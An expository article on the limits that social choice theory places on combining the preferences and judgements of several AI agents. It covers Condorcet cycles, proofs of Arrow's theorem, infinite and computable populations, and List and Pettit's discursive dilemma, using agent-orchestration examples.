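# Social choice limits on aggregating preferences across multiple AI agents

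## Combining the views of several AI agents

Social choice theory studies rules that turn the views of several individuals into one collective decision. Economists, mathematicians and political theorists developed it to study voters and committees, but its theorems apply to anything that can rank options. That includes AI agents, which are AI systems that rank options, judge claims or take actions. When several agents disagree, the group needs a rule for deciding what to do.

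Suppose three agents must choose one of three plans, x, y and z. Agent 1 ranks x over y over z, agent 2 ranks y over z over x, and agent 3 ranks z over x over y. A natural way to decide is to compare the plans two at a time and take a majority vote on each pair.

| Comparison | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x or y | x | y | x | x, by 2 to 1 |
| y or z | y | y | z | y, by 2 to 1 |
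| z or x | x | z | z | z, by 2 to 1 |

Each agent has a consistent ranking, yet the group prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. This circular preference is called a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the problem in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) introduces its subject with the same three rankings.

A cycle leaves the group without a best plan, because whichever plan it picks, two of the three agents prefer the same other plan. It also gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes, because the same rankings can lead to any of the three plans. If the agents vote on x against y and then put the winner against z, they choose z. If they start with y against z, they choose x, and if they start with z against x, they choose y.

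### Preferences, judgements and answers

The views in this example are preferences, which rank outcomes as better or worse. If the plans are three holidays and agent 1 acts for someone who loves the sea, agent 2 can still rank the mountains first without being factually wrong.

Unlike preferences, judgements can be true or false. Agents make judgements when they decide whether a contract allows early termination, whether a file contains a security flaw, or how much rain will fall tomorrow. The philosopher Christian List and the economist Franz Dietrich study how groups should combine such judgements. *How groups make good decisions*, a summary of their work from List's university, LMU, gives jury verdicts and estimates of economic and weather variables as examples. Majority voting can produce contradictory judgements on connected questions.

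Agents can also propose answers to a question that has a right answer, such as a mathematics problem. The best rule is then the one that picks the right answer most often, and pooling answers can help a lot. In an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), *Q&A*, List described how Nicholas Miller, a social choice theorist, used the results of multiple-choice exams at the University of Maryland to construct a hypothetical student who always gave the most common answer in the class. This student did much better on average than the real ones. Condorcet's jury theorem explains this. If three agents each choose correctly between two answers 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is correct 78.4% of the time.

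Writers on AI do not always distinguish these cases. In *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, Tillmann (2025) found that most systems of several language models choose an answer by majority vote, by consensus or through a separate judge model. Tillmann then treats each agent's solution as its preference and infers from Arrow's theorem that no optimal procedure exists. That inference is doubtful, because an agent that answers 42 has not ranked 41 above 43, and the goal is the correct answer rather than a fair compromise between the agents. If one agent is far more accurate than the rest, always following it may be the best rule, even though it violates Arrow's conditions.

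Some systems collect full rankings of answers. Language Log's *LLM Council* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's description of a program of that name, in which several language models answer a question and rank one another's work before a "Chairman" model writes the final response. These rankings have the form of preferences but are judgements of quality, so they can be mistaken on a factual question. Rankings of plans often combine preferences with factual judgements. For example, Agent 1 may rank x first only because it expects x to be cheap, and better information about costs could then resolve its disagreement with the other agents without a vote.

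### One owner's agents and agents of different principals

A principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. Many groups of agents have only one principal. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes the usual design, in which one agent, called the orchestrator, divides a task into subtasks, assigns them to other agents and combines their outputs, for example by a vote.

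Other groups have agents with independent principals. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol for such groups and gives the example of two engineers, Alice and Bob, who work on the same code. Alice's agent starts fixing a security bug in two files while Bob's agent reorganises those files and a third. Neither engineer has authority over the other's agent. Agents that share a principal can always refer a conflict to that principal for a decision. Alice's and Bob's agents have no shared principal, so a resolution has to come from agreement between the two engineers, from an arbitration policy they accepted beforehand or from an arbiter they both recognise.

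AI agents already act on behalf of individual people. According to *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Qian et al., 2026), voice agents in the Qwen app and in Honor's YOYO assistant phone restaurants for consumers, and such an agent has to stay loyal to its principal while dealing helpfully with someone else. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees of the company. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with no human intervention once trading had begun. A market like this hardly needs social choice theory, because each sale needs the consent of only two parties and everyone else can go on with other trades. A joint decision is harder. Qian and colleagues also describe three family members whose agents must plan one trip. One family member wants to camp and another wants a boutique hotel, so they cannot all get their way on the same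 night.

In the three-agent example, if one company owns all three agents, it can end the cycle by picking a plan, and the only question is whether the plan is good. The company doesn't owe its agents an equal say, although listening to all of them may improve the decision. If the agents act for three members of a family, a rule that always follows agent 1 ignores the other two people whenever they disagree with the person agent 1 represents. The case for fairness conditions is therefore much stronger for the family than for the company.

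### Whether a language model has a preference ordering

Most theorems in this field assume that each agent has a preference ordering, which is a complete and transitive ranking of the options. Complete means that the ranking compares every pair of options, with ties allowed. Transitive means that if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z.

The simplest source of an ordering is an assigned goal. A developer who tells a scheduling agent to minimise cost has in effect ranked every plan whose cost the agent can estimate. An ordering can also come from the principal's instructions. In Project Deal, each agent worked from an interview of less than ten minutes in which its principal named items, prices and a negotiating style. The ordering is then the principal's, and the agent has to guess at any preferences the instructions don't cover, as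 when one participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

The evidence is mixed on whether models have orderings of their own, visible as a stable pattern in their choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reported that larger models' choices contain fewer cycles and better fit a single scale of value. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found much the same in seven models, which chose between outcomes such as policies or lives saved in different countries. A ranking fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices with 94% accuracy on average. But promising a model a highly ranked outcome as the reward for a good essay or translation did not motivate it. Judges preferred the resulting work to work done for a low-ranked outcome only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. Work done under a plain instruction to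 try hard won 77% of its comparisons.

Other tests found the choices themselves less consistent. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. In 36 of 60 sets of choices, a single ranking matched what the model chose at least half the time for every pair. When the required share was raised to nine times in ten, only 8 sets passed. Reversing the order in which the two violations were listed changed the ranking, or the way the choices violated it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. By the standard of *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a choice that flips with the listing order is a response to surface form and expresses no preference. Wasson and colleagues ran the models without step-by-step reasoning, which might have made their choices more consistent.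 Averaging over all the sets gave four of the five models a consistent ranking that matched none of the individual sets, so averaging may also explain some of the consistency in other studies.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models, all with 35 billion parameters or fewer, to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly every case, the choices were more inconsistent than a single ranking with random noise could produce. One model, choosing whom a runaway car should hit, picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted such choices better than one ranking did. If a model's choices come from such a mixture, the model can produce a cycle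 by itself, like the one among the three agents in the example. For Gemma 4 31B, however, one ranking was enough on three of the four tasks.

An assigned goal or clear instructions can supply the preference ordering that the theorems require, but a model's own leanings may not. Anyone who collects rankings from models should at least check that the rankings stay the same when the options are listed in a different order.

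### The conditions on a rule

A profile is the list of all the agents' orderings on one occasion. An aggregation rule turns each admissible profile into one collective ordering or, in other versions of the problem, one choice or one set of judgements. With three plans and ties allowed, each agent has 13 possible orderings, so three agents can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which rules could meet a short list of conditions across all possible profiles.

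*Unrestricted domain* requires the rule to work for every possible profile, because people usually have to choose a rule before they know how the agents will rank the plans. Arrow also required the result to be an ordering, complete and transitive like the agents' rankings. Otherwise the final choice can depend on the order of the votes, as it did above.

*Weak Pareto* requires the collective ordering to rank x above y whenever every agent strictly prefers x to y, because overriding a unanimous preference would serve none of the agents.

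*Independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA, requires that the collective ranking of x and y depend only on how the agents rank x and y. If agent 1 moves z from last place to first but still ranks x above y, and no other agent changes its ranking, the group's ranking of x and y must stay the same. This condition is appealing because opinions about a third plan should not decide between two others, and an agent should not be able to help x against y by misstating its opinion of z.

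*Non-dictatorship* excludes any rule with a dictator. In Arrow's sense, a dictator is a single agent whose strict preferences always become the collective preferences, whatever the other agents prefer. Getting its way on one occasion does not make an agent a dictator. If a rule has a dictator, the other agents can affect the result only where the dictator is indifferent, so there is little point in consulting them.

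Three further conditions come up often. *Anonymity* requires that the result stay the same if agents swap views, and it appeals wherever the principals have an equal claim. It is stricter than non-dictatorship, since a rule can give one agent two votes without making it a dictator. *Neutrality* requires the rule to treat all options alike, so that no plan starts with an advantage. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no agent can ever gain by misreporting its view. People want this because a rule can use only what the agents report, and, as *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) points out, a model's ballot can change a collective outcome.

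Arrow's framework uses only ordinal information, which tells us which of two options an agent ranks higher. Arrow left out cardinal information, which also tells us how much more the agent prefers that option, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

Pairwise majority voting does well against this list. The votes on each pair can be counted in any profile, so the domain is unrestricted. If all three agents prefer x to y, x wins by three votes to none, as weak Pareto requires. The count between x and y uses no information about z, which satisfies IIA. No agent is a dictator, because a dictator never loses a comparison and each agent in the example loses one by two votes to one: agent 1 on z against x, agent 2 on x against y, and agent 3 on y against z. Majority voting is also anonymous and neutral. Its only failure is that it does not always produce an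 ordering, as the cycle in the example shows.

A different rule can remove the cycle. For instance, the group could always adopt agent 1's ranking, which meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship. But by Arrow's theorem, no rule meets them all when there are three or more options. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) tie the theorem closely to the example in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*. They prove that any rule meeting all the constraints other than transitivity will, for some profile, produce a cycle through every available option.

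### What people conclude from the theorems

The theorems are mathematical statements, so it takes a further argument to support the position that they favour a decisive authority, meaning a single agent, person or body that decides for everyone. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) presents Arrow's theorem as a description of dictatorship, the only kind of rule that satisfies both Pareto and IIA. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) likewise calls the conditions impossible to meet together "unless we are willing to use a dictatorship".

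Others argue that every aggregation rule gives up some desirable property, and that which one a group can best do without depends on what it is deciding. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that Arrow's result led to a huge literature on what becomes possible when one of his conditions is weakened.

The theorems can also seem to support dividing authority among agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. If a group has no single will, no single agent can claim to carry it out, and it may be safer to give different agents the final decision on different matters, or the power to block one another.

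A fourth position is that the theorems rest on too little information. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) describes Arrow's result as a limit on what rankings alone can support. It credits the economist Amartya Sen with showing that more rules become available once agents can be compared, for instance by saying that one gains more than another from a move from x to y. In the three-agent example, there would be a reason to choose z if evidence showed that agent 3's principal would gain far more from it than the other two would from their own first choices.

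## Arrow's theorem and its proof

In its exact form, Arrow's theorem is as follows:

> Suppose a finite group of at least two agents ranks at least three options. If an aggregation rule accepts every profile of preference orderings, always produces a preference ordering, and satisfies weak Pareto and IIA, then it has a dictator.

The theorem would be false with only two options, because majority voting cannot produce a cycle with fewer than three and so meets every condition. It would be trivial with one agent, because weak Pareto alone makes that agent a dictator.

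Arrow published the first version of the theorem in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) while still a graduate student, and his book *Social Choice and Individual Values* followed in 1951. His original conditions were slightly different. In place of weak Pareto, he required that an option never fall in the collective ranking because agents ranked it higher, and that no collective comparison be fixed in advance. He also required the rule to handle every combination of rankings only for some set of three options. In 1957 Julian Blau showed that this last requirement was too weak when there are more than three options. Arrow corrected it in the book's 1963 second edition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the conditions in the form standard since then.

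The proof uses coalitions, or sets of agents, that can force a result. A coalition is decisive for x over y if the collective ordering ranks x strictly above y whenever all the coalition's members strictly prefer x to y, whatever the other agents prefer. A coalition is called decisive if it is decisive for every pair of options. Weak Pareto makes the set of all agents decisive, and the proof shrinks that set until one agent remains. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* uses the same idea for agents whose rankings have no ties. The version below allows ties and assumes that the rule meets every condition in the theorem except non-dictatorship.

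### From one pair to every pair

Suppose that in some profile every member of a coalition C strictly prefers x to y, every other agent strictly prefers y to x, and the collective ordering ranks x strictly above y. By IIA, the collective ordering also ranks x strictly above y in every other profile where the agents divide over x and y in the same way. C is in fact decisive for every pair of options.

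To see this, take a third option z and any profile in which all members of C strictly prefer x to z. The other agents may rank x and z however they like. Now build a second profile by moving y:

| Agents | Ranking in the second profile |
|---|---|
| Members of C | x over y over z |
| All other agents | y over both x and z, which stay in the order they had |

If there are further options, every agent can rank them at the bottom. The rule accepts this profile because its domain is unrestricted. The collective ordering ranks x above y because C prevails on that pair when all other agents oppose it, as they do here. It ranks y above z by weak Pareto, because every agent prefers y to z, so by transitivity it ranks x above z. No agent ranks x and z differently in the two profiles, so by IIA the collective ordering also ranks x above z in the first profile. The first profile could be any in which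 all of C's members prefer x to z, so C is decisive for x over z.

A similar argument applies when we replace the winning option instead of the losing one. Take any profile in which all members of C strictly prefer z to y. In a second profile, the members of C rank z over x over y, and the other agents move x below both z and y. Now every agent prefers z to x, and C's preference for x over y still prevails. The collective ordering therefore ranks z above x and x above y, so it ranks z above y.

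So if C is decisive for one pair of options, it is also decisive for any pair formed by replacing one of them with a third option. Repeating this step shows that C is decisive for every pair. For example, if C is decisive for x over y, it is also decisive for x over z, then for y over z, and then for y over x. The same argument covers any additional options.

### Splitting a decisive coalition

If a decisive coalition has two or more members, it can be split into two smaller coalitions in any way, and one of the two will be decisive. The three-plan example shows why. Suppose that agents 1 and 2 together are decisive, and that the agents have the rankings that produced the cycle:

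| Agent | Ranking | y or z | z or x | x or y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x over y over z | y | x | x |
| 2 | y over z over x | y | z | y |
| 3 | z over x over y | z | z | x |

Agents 1 and 2 both prefer y to z, so the collective ordering ranks y above z. Because the ordering is complete, it must also compare x and z, and there are two possibilities.

The collective ranking may place x strictly above z. In that case, agent 1 is decisive for every pair, because the ranking matches agent 1's preference even though all the other agents prefer z to x.

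Otherwise it ranks z at least as high as x. Since it ranks y above z, it must rank y strictly above x by transitivity. Agent 2 prefers y to x and every other agent prefers x to y, so in this case agent 2 is decisive for every pair.

The same argument works for larger groups. One part of the coalition takes agent 1's ranking, the other part takes agent 2's, and any agents outside the coalition take agent 3's.

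Majority voting fails at this point. Any two of the three agents form a majority, so agents 1 and 2 are decisive and y ranks above z. Agents 2 and 3 also form a majority, and they put z above x. An ordering would then have to rank y above x, but only agent 2 prefers y to x. The other two agents form a majority for x over y, so the result is a cycle.

### Down to one agent

The set of all agents is decisive by weak Pareto. When a decisive coalition with more than one member is split into two nonempty parts, one of the parts is also decisive. Since there are finitely many agents, repeatedly splitting the decisive part ends at a single decisive agent. Whenever this agent strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ordering ranks the first strictly above the second. The agent is therefore a dictator, which completes the proof.

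The proof allows ties in the collective ordering, so a rule can't avoid this result by declaring the plans tied whenever the agents disagree. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* also gives a direct argument for agents whose own rankings contain no ties. Suppose a rule declares x and y tied in some profile, and consider two ways of moving z.

In one new profile, the agents who prefer x to y put z between them, and the rest put z at the top. Every agent then prefers z to y, so the collective ordering ranks z above y and therefore above x, which is tied with y. In the other new profile, the agents who prefer x to y put z at the bottom, and the rest put z between y and x. Every agent then prefers y to z, so the collective ordering ranks both y and x above z. But each agent ranks x and z the same way in both new profiles, so by IIA the collective ranking of x and z must also be the same in both,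 which is a contradiction.

### Building the cycle

The proof above starts from the conditions and shows that there must be a dictator. D'Antoni (2025), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, instead starts from a rule without a dictator and shows how to find a profile for which the rule leads to a contradiction. D'Antoni's proof covers rankings without ties, and Livson and Prokopenko extended it to rankings with ties.

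The method records each ranking as the answers to three questions: is x above y, is y above z, and is z above x? An agent with a consistent ranking and no ties must answer yes at least once and no at least once, because three yeses or three noes would form a cycle. Under IIA, the collective answer to each question depends only on the agents' answers to that question. To produce a collective cycle, the proof only needs to find answers that give a collective yes to all three questions even though each agent answers no at least once.

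Consider an orchestrator with two votes and three other agents with one vote each. They decide every pair by a majority of the five votes. The orchestrator and agent 1 can win together, but neither can win alone against everyone else. The method gives these answers:

| Question | Orchestrator (2 votes) | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Votes for yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is x above y? | yes | yes | no | no | 3 of 5 |
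| Is y above z? | yes | no | yes | yes | 4 of 5 |
| Is z above x? | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 5 |

On the first question, the members of the winning coalition answer yes and everyone else answers no, so the group answers yes. On the other two questions, all the outsiders answer yes, and each coalition member answers yes to one and no to the other. Only part of the coalition answers no to each of these questions, which is too few to win, so the group answers yes to both. Every agent has a consistent ranking (the orchestrator's is x over y over z), but the group's three answers form a cycle.

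The same steps work for any winning coalition that has at least two members to divide and would lose if any one member left. If a single agent can win against everyone else, that agent is a dictator. Giving the orchestrator more votes therefore does not remove the cycles until it holds more than half of the votes, at which point the other agents' votes no longer matter. The method also assumes that the same coalitions win on every pair. For rules that treat some pairs differently, Livson and Prokopenko construct a cycle from that difference.

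These proofs give a designer a specific profile on which to test a rule. The longer cycles that Livson and Prokopenko found pass through every option, so for each option there is another that the group prefers. With four plans, a cycle among only x, y and z would do no harm if the group preferred the fourth plan to all of them. The proofs do not show how often such profiles occur, and a group whose agents mostly agree might never produce one.

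### Why the group cannot adopt a compromise ranking

A proof published in October 2026 gives another view of the theorem. Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, considers agents and rules whose rankings have no ties. Suppose a rule responds to the three-agent cycle with a ranking that none of the agents holds, x over z over y. Now let the agents change their rankings as follows:

| Agent | Old ranking | New ranking |
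|---|---|---|
| 1 | x over y over z | y over x over z |
| 2 | y over z over x | y over z over x |
| 3 | z over x over y | z over y over x |

No agent has changed its ranking of x and z, or of z and y. By IIA, the group still ranks x above z and z above y, so by transitivity it ranks x above y. But all three agents now prefer y to x, so the rule violates weak Pareto.

Bonifacio gives a general method for making such changes with any finite number of options. For each agent, the method cuts the collective ranking between any two neighbouring options that the agent ranks the other way round, then reverses the order of the pieces while leaving each piece intact. The result is the agent's new ranking. If the agent disagrees with the collective ranking, there is at least one cut, so the new ranking puts the group's last option above its first. If every agent disagrees with the collective ranking,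 the new profile violates weak Pareto. A rule that meets the conditions must therefore always adopt, in full, a ranking that one of the agents submitted.

Bonifacio calls a profile dictatorial if the collective ranking matches some agent's ranking and no agent with a different ranking can change the collective ranking by altering its own report. This definition allows the rule to follow different agents at different profiles. The proof first shows that weak Pareto and IIA make every profile dictatorial. It then shows that if every profile is dictatorial, the rule follows the same agent in all of them. Only the second step requires the number of agents to be finite.

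### Infinitely many agents

The proof by decisive coalitions also needs a finite number of agents, because otherwise the splitting may never end. Suppose the agents are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. Either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered agents are decisive, and that coalition can be split again, but every decisive coalition produced by the splitting may be infinite.

In 1970 Peter Fishburn proved that rules meeting all of Arrow's conditions exist for infinite populations. According to Eastaugh's *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023), Blau apparently knew this by 1960 but never published a proof.

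Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann explained the structure of these rules in 1972. For any rule that satisfies weak Pareto and IIA, whether the population is finite or infinite, the decisive coalitions have two properties:

- For every coalition, either the coalition or the set of all agents outside it is decisive, but never both. Splitting the set of all agents leaves at least one decisive part, and two separate decisive coalitions could force opposite results.
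- If two coalitions are decisive, so is the set of agents who belong to both. Split the first coalition into the agents it shares with the second and those it does not. The agents it does not share cannot be decisive, because they are separate from the second coalition, so the shared agents must be.

Mathematicians call a family of sets with these properties an ultrafilter. In a finite population, every ultrafilter consists of all the coalitions that contain one particular agent, who is the dictator. In an infinite population there are other ultrafilters, and each gives a rule without a dictator.

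Such a rule is still far from democratic. No finite coalition can be decisive, because repeatedly splitting it would produce a dictator. The agents outside any finite coalition are therefore jointly decisive. If the first billion agents, or any other finite number, prefer x to y and all later agents prefer y to x, the rule ranks y above x.

An infinite coalition can be decisive even if it is a tiny share of the population. Suppose we can measure each coalition's share, every coalition can be divided into two halves of equal share, and each single agent's share is zero. One half of the population is then decisive, as is one half of that half, and after seven divisions the decisive coalition has less than 1% of the population. The divisions can continue without limit, so a decisive coalition can be arbitrarily small. Mihara (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible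 invisible dictators*, quotes Kirman and Sondermann's name for this, an "invisible dictator".

*Social Choice with Infinite Populations* (1997) describes a rule that follows the last agent in a sequence. In a finite population, that agent is a dictator. An infinite sequence has no last agent, so the rule selects the preference that the sequence approaches in the limit. This rule has no dictator, but it is a limit of dictatorial rules, and arbitrarily small groups of agents can impose their preferences on everyone.

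### Rules that a computer can carry out

Fishburn's proof shows that a suitable rule exists but doesn't give a way to carry it out. Eastaugh explains that, for infinite populations in general, the proof needs an assumption about infinite sets that goes beyond the basic axioms of set theory. The axiom of choice implies this assumption, but it doesn't describe the sets whose existence it guarantees. Arrow's theorem needs no such assumption, and Eastaugh proves it in a weak system of arithmetic that deals only with finite calculations.

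In *Arrow's Theorem and Turing computability*, Mihara (1997) required that an algorithm be able to apply the rule. There are infinitely many agents, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Their preferences can't all be listed, so a profile on two options x and y is given as a set of programs that compute, from any agent's number, which option that agent prefers. The rule is computable in Mihara's sense if, for each pair of options, some algorithm can read these programs and decide whether the group prefers x to y. Mihara proved that every computable rule satisfying weak Pareto and IIA has a dictator.

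The reason is that an algorithm must stop after finitely many steps, while a rule without a dictator can ignore any finite number of agents. Suppose that an algorithm did compute such a rule. We could then write a program that describes a profile and also runs the algorithm on that same profile. (A standard theorem in the theory of computation allows a program to use its own text in this way.) The program reports that agents 0, 1, 2 and so on prefer x to y for as long as the algorithm is still running. What it reports about later agents depends on how the algorithm finishes:

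- If the algorithm decides that the group prefers x to y, the program reports that all later agents prefer y to x. Only finitely many agents then prefer x, so a rule without a dictator must rank y above x, and the algorithm was wrong.
- If the algorithm decides anything else, the program reports that all later agents prefer x to y. Every agent then prefers x, so weak Pareto requires x to rank above y, and the algorithm was wrong again.

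In the 1999 paper, Mihara described a specific rule that has no dictator. The rule goes through a list of all the coalitions whose membership an algorithm can determine. It accepts a coalition as a "majority" if infinitely many agents belong both to it and to every coalition accepted so far. The group prefers x to y exactly when the agents with that preference form an accepted coalition. Mihara showed that applying this rule requires a device that can always determine whether a program will list finitely or infinitely many numbers, which no computer can do for every program.

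Mihara uses the algorithm to model a central authority that applies a rule without personal judgement, so the result does not depend on who carries it out. The model fits AI agents closely, because any software that combines their preferences is an algorithm. Even with infinitely many agents, such software could avoid a dictator only by violating one of Arrow's other conditions.

When the numbers of agents and options are fixed and finite, every rule is computable. A table with 2,197 rows, one for each profile, can store any rule for three agents and three plans. In *Recasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as Gödelian Incomputability*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) connect the finite theorem with incomputability in a more abstract sense, which concerns whether certain facts about a profile can be recovered from the collective ranking alone. Their result does not imply that a rule for three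 agents is hard to compute.

### Very large populations

Arrow's theorem applies in full to a billion agents, because their number is still finite. Repeatedly splitting the decisive coalition as evenly as possible leads to a single dictator in at most 30 splits. Fishburn's rules depend on the splitting never ending, so a larger finite population does not gradually come closer to his result. The difficulty does not depend on having many agents, since *A Combinatorial Topology Approach to Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* proves that the theorem for two agents and three options implies it for every larger finite number of agents and options.

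The number of AI agents in a system can change as an operator starts new ones or shuts them down. Arrow's theorem concerns a fixed set of agents, so it applies separately to each set the system might contain, and the dictator can differ between sets. For example, a rule could follow agent 1 when there are 1,000 agents and agent 2 when there are 1,001. Starting one more agent would then transfer all the power from agent 1 to agent 2, even if the new agent had no influence of its own.

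An infinite population can also represent a few agents who are uncertain about the future. Mihara gives the example of a regulator that asks experts how a new medicine should be used before anyone knows its benefits and costs. Each expert can say which policy would be best under each possible set of facts. If we count each pairing of an expert with a set of facts as a separate "individual", a few experts can form an infinite population.

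AI agents could also report conditional preferences of this kind. But if the software distinguishes only finitely many possible futures, there are only finitely many pairs of an agent and a future, and Arrow's theorem applies with each pair treated as a voter. The dictator would then be one agent in one possible future. If three agents were planning a trip, for example, the rule might always follow what agent 2 would want if it rained on the first day, however unlikely rain was.

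## Judgements on connected questions

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, but groups of agents often have to decide what is true. Suppose three agents review a change to a piece of software and must judge three statements:

- p: the change passed its tests.
- If p, then q: if the change passed its tests, it is safe to release.
- q: the change is safe to release.

Logicians count "if p, then q" as false only when p is true and q is false. The agents judge as follows:

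| | p | If p, then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | true | true | true |
| Agent 2 | true | false | false |
| Agent 3 | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |

Agent 1 trusts the tests and believes the change passed them, so it judges the change safe. Agent 2 agrees that the change passed but thinks the tests missed a fault, so it judges the change unsafe. Agent 3 trusts the tests but believes the change failed one, so it also judges the change unsafe. Each agent is consistent, but by two votes to one the group holds that the change passed, that passing makes it safe, and that it is not safe, which cannot all be true.

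This problem is called the discursive dilemma. In a version that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described in 1986, three judges agree that a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. A majority can find that each condition was met, even though most of the judges find the defendant not liable.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a starker example. Three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to make the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice even though a majority accepts each condition.

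### List and Pettit's theorem

Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem applies whenever a group must judge two separate statements, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and the negations of all these. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, adds that it also holds with "if P, then Q" in place of "P and Q". No aggregation rule then meets all of these conditions:

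- *Universal domain*: the rule accepts every profile in which each agent's judgements are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Complete means that the agent accepts either each statement or its negation. Deductively closed means that it also accepts any statement under consideration that follows from the ones it accepts.
- *Collective rationality*: the group's judgements are complete, consistent and deductively closed too.
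- *Anonymity*: the same condition as for rankings.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgement on a statement depends only on the agents' judgements on that statement, and it does so in the same way for every statement.

The software example proves the theorem for three agents. Under anonymity and systematicity, the group's judgement on a statement can depend only on how many agents accept it. Two agents accept p, two accept "if p, then q", and two accept "not q", so the group must accept all three statements or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "not p", q, and the denial of "if p, then q". These are also contradictory, because "if p, then q" can be false only when p is true.

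With an even number of agents, half can accept a statement and the other half its negation, so the group must accept both or neither. For larger odd groups, List and Pettit use "P and Q" and add agents in pairs that keep the relevant counts equal. The argument doesn't depend on the larger side winning, so it also rules out two-thirds majorities and even a rule that always sides with the minority.

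### The connection with Arrow's theorem

A ranking can be written as a set of judgements. An agent that ranks x over y over z accepts "x is better than y", "y is better than z" and "x is better than z". Transitivity connects these statements the way logic connects p, "if p, then q" and q, so a cycle is an inconsistent set of majority judgements.

In a companion paper with the same main title, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) compare the two theorems and conclude that neither follows directly from the other. Arrow's conditions are weaker in two ways. He excludes only dictators, while List and Pettit require anonymity. IIA also allows a rule to treat different pairs of options differently, while systematicity does not. But Arrow needs weak Pareto, and List and Pettit do not, so their theorem applies even to rules that ignore unanimous agreement.

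List reports a later theorem that, without anonymity, the remaining conditions allow only dictatorships and "inverse dictatorships", which always adopt the opposite of one agent's judgements. If the statements are connected tightly enough, any rule that judges each statement separately and respects unanimity is a dictatorship, even if it treats some statements differently from others. Statements that rank three or more options are connected tightly enough, so Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties is a special case.

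The three statements about the software are not. Consider a rule that accepts p only if every agent accepts it, and accepts each of the other two statements unless every agent rejects it. This rule is anonymous, treats each statement separately and always produces consistent judgements. But a consistent rule is not necessarily useful. In the example, this one produces the conclusion that the change failed its tests and is safe to release, which no agent believes.

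List and Pettit's companion paper builds on work by the mathematician Donald Saari to explain why both theorems arise. Suppose two of three confused agents accept p and "if p, then q" but reject q, and the third does the reverse. Their vote totals are the same as in the software example. A rule that uses only the totals for each statement gives the same result whether the agents are consistent or confused, so it is unsurprising that the result can be inconsistent.

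### Ways out and what they cost

The most promising escapes let the group's judgement on one statement depend on its judgements on others. In one, the group votes on the premises. It accepts p and "if p, then q" by majority and infers that the change is safe. This gives the group reasons for its conclusion, but it also means releasing software that two of the three agents consider unsafe. In the pay example, the same method would impose a sacrifice that every employee opposes. People may also disagree about which statements are the premises, since a group could just as well start from "the change passed" and "the change is unsafe" and infer that the tests are inadequate. And if most agents think the change failed its tests, the group's judgements on p and "if p, then q" do not settle whether it is safe.

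The group could instead vote only on the conclusion, q, and would then block the release. This decision would follow the majority's opinion about safety, but the group would have no collective view of what went wrong, so it couldn't tell the engineers whether to repair the change or improve the tests.

Another method settles the statements in a fixed order. The group takes a majority vote on each one unless its earlier decisions already determine the answer. In the example, the result depends on which statement comes last:

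| Last statement | Group's judgements | Agent with the same judgements |
|---|---|---|
| q | passed; passing makes it safe; safe | Agent 1 |
| If p, then q | passed; passing does not make it safe; unsafe | Agent 2 |
| p | failed; passing makes it safe; unsafe | Agent 3 |

The majority is overruled on whichever statement comes last, so whoever sets the order can choose the result, as with the pairwise votes on three plans. List notes that an order can still be justified if some questions have a higher status than others, as constitutional questions do over ordinary law.

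A fourth method chooses the consistent set of judgements closest to those of the agents. One way to measure distance is to count the statements on which two sets differ. In the example, each agent's set differs from each of the others on two statements, so its total distance from the three agents is 4. The only other consistent set has a total distance of 5. The three agents' sets therefore tie, and the group needs some other way to choose between them.

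If three of seven agents hold agent 1's judgements, two hold agent 2's and two hold agent 3's, this method chooses agent 1's judgements. It overturns the narrowest majority, the 4 to 3 vote against q. The method gives every statement equal weight, so if the list includes the same statement twice in different words, a disagreement about it counts double.

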